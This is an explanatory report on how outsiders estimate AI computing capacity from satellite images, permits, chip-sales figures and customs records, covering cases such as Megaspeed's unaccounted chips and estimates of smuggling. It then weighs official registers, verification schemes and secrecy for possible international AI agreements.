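Epoch AI maintains a public database that combines images, permits and company statements. Anyone can download and reuse it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The database is comparable to a seismic bulletin, and the high-resolution images behind it to the waveform data. Outsiders who want to repeat the analysis with new images generally have to buy them.

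The main calculation starts from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and diameter of a unit's fans predict how much heat it can remove. It uses this cooling capacity to estimate the site's IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states that the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the capacity is

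(144,480 / 3) × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. Epoch AI has had only two such direct checks, and both agreed closely. At other sites where it could compare the model with another estimate, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. Because Epoch AI tuned the model partly to those sites, errors elsewhere may be larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

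The model can fail badly when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

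On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site in China, so the method can also be used in countries that do not publish permits. But there are fewer documents to check the images against, and Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building.

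### From megawatts to operations

The Abilene estimate can be used to calculate how much computing one building could do in 90 days. The result depends on the chips, and this example assumes Nvidia B200s in the 72-chip racks on which Epoch AI bases its overhead figures. Operators were using B200s widely in 2026, though newer chips were also reaching the market.

Some of the 147 megawatts goes to cooling and lighting. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site of this type needs 1.4 times its IT power at peak, which leaves

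147 / 1.4 = 105 MW

for the computers. Each B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, and the processors, memory and networking around it multiply that by about 1.74. The number of chips is therefore

105,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 50,000

A B200 performs at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most large training runs use. The building's peak rate is therefore 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so it could perform at most about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in that time.

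No real job achieves the peak rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming that they reach 35 per cent of it, the building performs about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Each step adds uncertainty:

| Quantity | Central value | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 105 MW | 1.4 |
| Computing per megawatt | That of the B200 | 1.4 |
| Share of peak rate achieved | 35% | 1.5 |

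The first factor is Epoch AI's. The second allows for a different mix of chips, and the third is an assumption that covers shares from 23 to 53 per cent. If the errors are independent, the combined factor *F* follows from the individual factors *k*:

ln F = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²]

This gives a factor of 1.9, or a range from about 3.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If all three errors were in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.9. The uncertainty is comparable to that of a seismic yield estimate for a test site without good calibration.

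Estimating computing capacity from power depends on the type of chip, much as estimating yield depends on the type of rock, but chips change every year or two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts of IT power, or 840 per megawatt. The B200 calculation for Abilene gives about 1,200 per megawatt. By late 2028, Epoch AI expects Omaha to have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst who knew the power exactly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge the capacity by a factor of two or three.

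The estimate is still precise enough for some purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed international agreements that would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. At the central estimate, the Abilene building could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three hours and 10²⁷ in about 130 days, though the second figure could be anywhere between 70 and 250 days. An outsider could therefore be confident that the building was large enough to exceed the lowest limit, but not that it could exceed the highest within a few months.

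### Capacity and use

None of these calculations shows what the chips did, because a building gives off much the same heat whether it is training a new model, answering users' questions or running a scientific simulation. Similarly, a seismogram alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive gas can reveal that it was. A training run releases nothing comparable that a distant sensor could detect.

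The number of operations is also a poor guide to any single job. The Abilene building could spend its 90 days on one training run or on thousands of small ones. Several companies may share a site, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using it because AI companies' agreements to rent computing from cloud providers are often secret.

Public data can expose a false claim about size. If a company claimed to have trained a model with 10²⁸ operations in 90 days at the Abilene building alone, the claim would have to be false, because the building's power supply supports only a fifth of that many operations, even at the peak rate. Images and power data cannot test a claim that a large site has done no prohibited training.

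### Splitting the work and hiding the power

To avoid detection, a company or government could divide its chips among small sites. Under the same assumptions about use, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, performs 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That exceeds the 10²⁵ limit in one of the proposed agreements. Nineteen such sites could together reach 10²⁷.

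To train a single model, the sites would have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between them would waste some of the computing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that training methods which need less communication are making it easier to split the work across sites. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. Both trends shrink the site an inspector would have to find, while the detection limit for satellites stays the same.

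Splitting work between buildings also makes data centres harder to count. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share an operator or an owner of the hardware. It does not require a network connection between them. The database could therefore list a company's buildings in several states separately even if the company uses them as one machine. It may also list two neighbouring buildings as one site when they run separate jobs.

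Hiding a single large site is harder because all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat, and Epoch AI points out that large chillers are difficult to conceal. But the operator can choose how the heat leaves. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. An operator trying to hide a site could also discharge the heat into a river or place the chips in a factory that already used a lot of electricity.

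Generating power on site avoids a grid connection but creates other signals. In Southaven, the first public sign of the turbines was their noise, which neighbours complained about in November 2025. Thermal cameras then found the turbines easily. This evidence depended on people being able to live and fly nearby. Satellites can photograph any country without its consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and obtaining customers' electricity records requires help from its utilities. The evidence from Memphis would have been much harder to obtain in China or Russia.

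Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though they acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied concealment. The upper end is close to the capacity of the Abilene building, which is equivalent to about 126,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests combining images with inspections of suspicious sites. It adds that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip are useful even when the work is split among small clusters. The total computing power that could be hidden depends on how many chips manufacturers have sold and how many of those researchers can trace.

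## Chip sales, company filings and official registers as open data on AI computing

Nobody publishes a list of the world's AI chips and where they are, so researchers piece one together from customs declarations, company accounts and court files. A chip sale appears in these records only if the people involved enter it, and they can enter it falsely, whereas an underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester reports it.

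In one American case, a man named Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo told The Wire China that it treated the deal as a standard domestic sale and that the customer falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". Anyone reading Lenovo's sales records would have concluded that the chips were staying in the United States.

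Falsifying every record of a chip sale is harder than falsifying one, because the seller, the carrier, the buyer and the customs services of two countries may each keep their own, and they do not all have the same reason to lie. Comparing these records is the nearest equivalent to comparing readings from different seismic stations.

### Customs statistics

A shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs. Selling these chips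 is legal inside China, so the smuggler has much less reason to hide them on arrival.

The gap has other possible causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a server made in Malaysia goes to China through Singapore, China could therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

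Customs categories are too broad to identify AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the product codes in Taiwan's public export data do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Trade statistics on chips also leave out chips imported inside other products. The United States uses enough chips that it should be importing about 15 per cent of world production, but AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that it reports only 3 per cent of world chip imports.

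Records of individual shipments are more informative when they name the product. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so it would have missed any that were declared as "computer parts".

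Some of the most specific evidence comes from Chinese documents. C4ADS found government records showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, tax invoices show that the server company Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with banned chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million.

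In late November 2026 a spokesman for the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had been shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Chinese financing records had listed a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). A loan document shows what a borrower declared, so it is weaker evidence than a photograph of the rack or its serial number. China could also stop publishing such records.

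### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter. Investors could sue and prosecutors could bring charges if the figure were false, so it is probably more reliable than most customs entries. But it is a sum of money, and Nvidia does not consistently publish how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number of each model as

N = R × s / p

where *R* is the revenue from computing products, *s* the model's share of it and *p* the average price. The share comes mainly from remarks on earnings calls and the price from press and analyst reports. Google, for example, reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. At that price, $10 billion of revenue represents about 267,000 chips. If the true price were $45,000, it would be 222,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts most of its estimates within a factor of about 1.5 of the true number.

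Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia said its five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, but not how much each one spent. Those companies publish their total capital spending without separating AI chips. Epoch AI therefore relies on analysts' estimates, which can be far off. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. Meta had planned to buy 340,000 and never confirmed whether it did.

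Nvidia's filings also may not show who ends up with a chip, because Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer. Epoch AI notes that this customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that most of Nvidia's data-centre chips pass through such intermediaries. Smugglers can therefore obtain chips after the last transaction that appears in Nvidia's accounts.

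At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so everyone else held roughly 6 million. The owners of this remainder include Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects and research laboratories, but outsiders have no full breakdown of it.

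Estimates of the world total are too imprecise to reveal a hidden site. A secret data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 0.5 per cent of the total. Even a 5 per cent error in estimated chip sales would amount to a million H100-equivalents, or ten such sites. Comparing the records of a single company is more promising.

### The Megaspeed reconciliation

Megaspeed, a cloud provider registered in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Thairath Online, customs data from those two countries show that the company imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Both figures come from a Bloomberg investigation, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes.

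| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported, from customs data | 136,000 |
| Catalogued by Nvidia | 86,000 |
| Remainder | 50,000 |

The remainder is 37 per cent of the imports, worth $1.7 billion at the average import price of about $34,000 a chip. Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of these chips were B200s, which would make the remainder equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, close to the capacity of the data-centre building in Abilene.

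Timing may explain part of the gap. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, the last month the customs total covers. If Nvidia finished its inspections before any of them arrived, the unexplained remainder falls to about 32,000. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, which leaves open how Megaspeed got the November chips.

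Stanciuc also describes the shortfall differently, saying that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, the number was wrong by 50,000. An incomplete sales list would not mean that chips had left the data centres. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it gave no number. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

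Public information therefore does not account for the 50,000 chips, but this is not evidence that anyone smuggled them. Outsiders can repeat the subtraction but cannot check Nvidia's count. Investigators have the records that could explain the gap. The US Commerce Department requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore has been investigating suspected false declarations since February 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)).

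Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has cooperated with US authorities. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A count that the company pays for will persuade few sceptics unless someone else can check the serial numbers.

### How many chips were smuggled

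Epoch AI added up all the public allegations of chips diverted to China or missing by the end of 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and an American indictment over servers made by Supermicro. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of equipment was diverted but explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China.

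To get from allegations to a total, Epoch AI has to guess how much smuggling goes unnoticed. In simplified form, the calculation is

total = A × q / d

where *A* is the alleged quantity, *q* the share that really reached China and *d* the proportion of smuggling that comes to light. If *q* is a half and *d* is 25 per cent, the total is 564,000. With *d* at 10 per cent it is 1.4 million, and at 80 per cent it is 176,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 by this route. Its central value for *d* draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

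Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median was 700,000. Averaging the two sets of simulations gives a combined estimate of 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. Averaging also narrows the range, which makes the combined estimate look somewhat more certain than either estimate alone.

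The dealer method comes from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, in H100-equivalents:

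| Estimate | Period | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The smuggling estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and all three depend on much the same newspaper investigations. When several seismologists calculate the yield of a test, they at least start from recordings that the tester did not make. The smuggling estimates are good evidence that the quantity of smuggled chips is in the hundreds of thousands, but they do little to support a more exact figure.

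### Official registers

The European Union already collects the kind of information that outsiders have to infer from satellite images. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Their operators report power demand, energy use, water use and other figures to a European database every year. By the assumptions used for Abilene, 500 kilowatts can power about 240 B200 chips. The threshold is a twentieth of the 10 megawatts that satellites can supposedly detect.

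Outsiders can see only totals for each country and for the EU. The 2024 regulation that set up the database requires the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual data centres confidential, on the grounds that they affect operators' commercial interests. The directive separately requires operators to publish information themselves, but exempts trade secrets. A researcher therefore cannot look up one company's report and compare it with an image of the building. Because the scheme concerns energy, it also does not distinguish a building full of AI chips from one that stores photographs.

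The EU's AI Act requires companies to report by model. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. At the central estimate, the Abilene building could perform that many operations in about 32 hours. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The company must also document the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, but it gives this information to regulators on request. The Act does not require the public list to include how much computing a model took or where it was done. If a company kept a model secret and understated its operations, the model would not appear on the list, and outsiders would have no measurement to check the list against.

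The United States briefly had a rule that came closer to a chip register. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, along with the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The Abilene building, with a peak rate of 2.5 × 10²⁰, would have exceeded that threshold. The reports were not for the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

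California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. Developers do not have to disclose in these documents how many chips they used or where the chips were. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests.

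An outsider can download the following:

| Record | Public | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Customs statistics | Totals by product code and country | Usually the buyer and the chip model |
| Company filings | Revenue and capital spending | Chips by customer and location |
| Epoch AI's datasets | Estimated sales, owners and imports | Paid industry research that could improve them |
| EU energy database | National and EU totals | Figures for each data centre |
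| EU AI Act | List of the most capable models | Operations, training time, energy |
| California's law | Safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports |

Epoch AI's datasets are the most useful of these, and anyone may reuse them if they credit the source, but they are estimates built from the other rows. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI computing and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

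### Who would see the data under an AI agreement

Governments may one day agree to limit AI training, and researchers have proposed ways to check that they comply. A chip registry would record who holds each chip, from the factory onwards. Operators would declare what jobs they ran, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the declarations were true. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips did prohibited work and inspectors examined *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

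P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are in violation, 300 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, provided that an inspector can recognise the prohibited work. Sampling covers only chips in the registry, so it would not find 50,000 chips that had dropped out of it. Such a scheme would therefore depend on the same reconciliation that proved so difficult for Megaspeed.

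The two 2025 verification studies discussed in connection with satellite images, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are mainly about governments checking one another. The first emphasises that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The second sets out six approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. It requires confidentiality from the start, so that a monitor can confirm compliance without learning a company's secrets. Under either plan, outside researchers would depend on what governments chose to release, much as they do with the test-ban treaty's closed stations.

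Under proposals for enforcing export controls, even fewer people would see the data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which sellers of computing would identify their clients, so that the US government can learn how China uses it. C4ADS wants companies and governments to verify who has the chips after a sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report diverted chips to the Commerce Department.

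### Secrecy and partial publication

The case for confidentiality is stronger for data on AI computing than for seismograms. A seismogram contains nothing about a weapon's design, but a thief or saboteur could use a full chip registry to find the most valuable equipment. Declared workloads would show competitors when a company was training a new model and how much it was spending. Smugglers could learn from detailed customs and inspection records which shipments attract attention.

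These arguments are weaker for some data than for others. Satellite images already show where the largest data centres are, so hiding their addresses protects little. Publishing totals would reveal even less. If a registry published quarterly counts of each type of chip in each country, outsiders could compare them with sales and customs figures and ask about any large discrepancy. They could not check individual companies, and in a country with only one or two large operators, the total would reveal almost as much as the individual figures.

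Delaying publication of the registry's entries would help protect commercial secrets. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. It therefore grows about sixfold in two years, so a rival would learn little of current value from entries that old. The registry's keepers could guard against tampering during the delay by immediately publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full data. When the data came out, anyone could recalculate the code to check whether an entry had been changed, but this would not expose an entry that was false from the beginning.

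Governments or foundations could also pay for a public sensor network alongside a confidential inspection system, as the GSN operates alongside the treaty's network. It might regularly collect thermal and high-resolution images of every known large site and publish them in a free archive. Operators would not control the measurements, and researchers could compare them with the registry's totals. This is the most valuable of the three options because it is the only one that does not rely on operators' records. It would reveal no trade secrets beyond those visible in images that customers can already buy.

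### What the chips are computing

Even a complete and honest registry would not record how the chips are used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not necessarily show who uses it, because customers can rent it from another country. Megaspeed rents chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, which American rules allow as long as the chips stay outside China. Chinese customers could be using all 136,000 chips even if every one were accounted for in Malaysia and Indonesia.

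Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing five leading AI developers use, based on their statements about power, financial filings and analysis of data centres. Its ranges are wide, partly because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide chips between AI research and their other businesses. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, but that figure combines research, training and answering users. No public data stream shows what any of these developers' chips are computing. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the hardware used for at least 40 per cent of the top models it examined.
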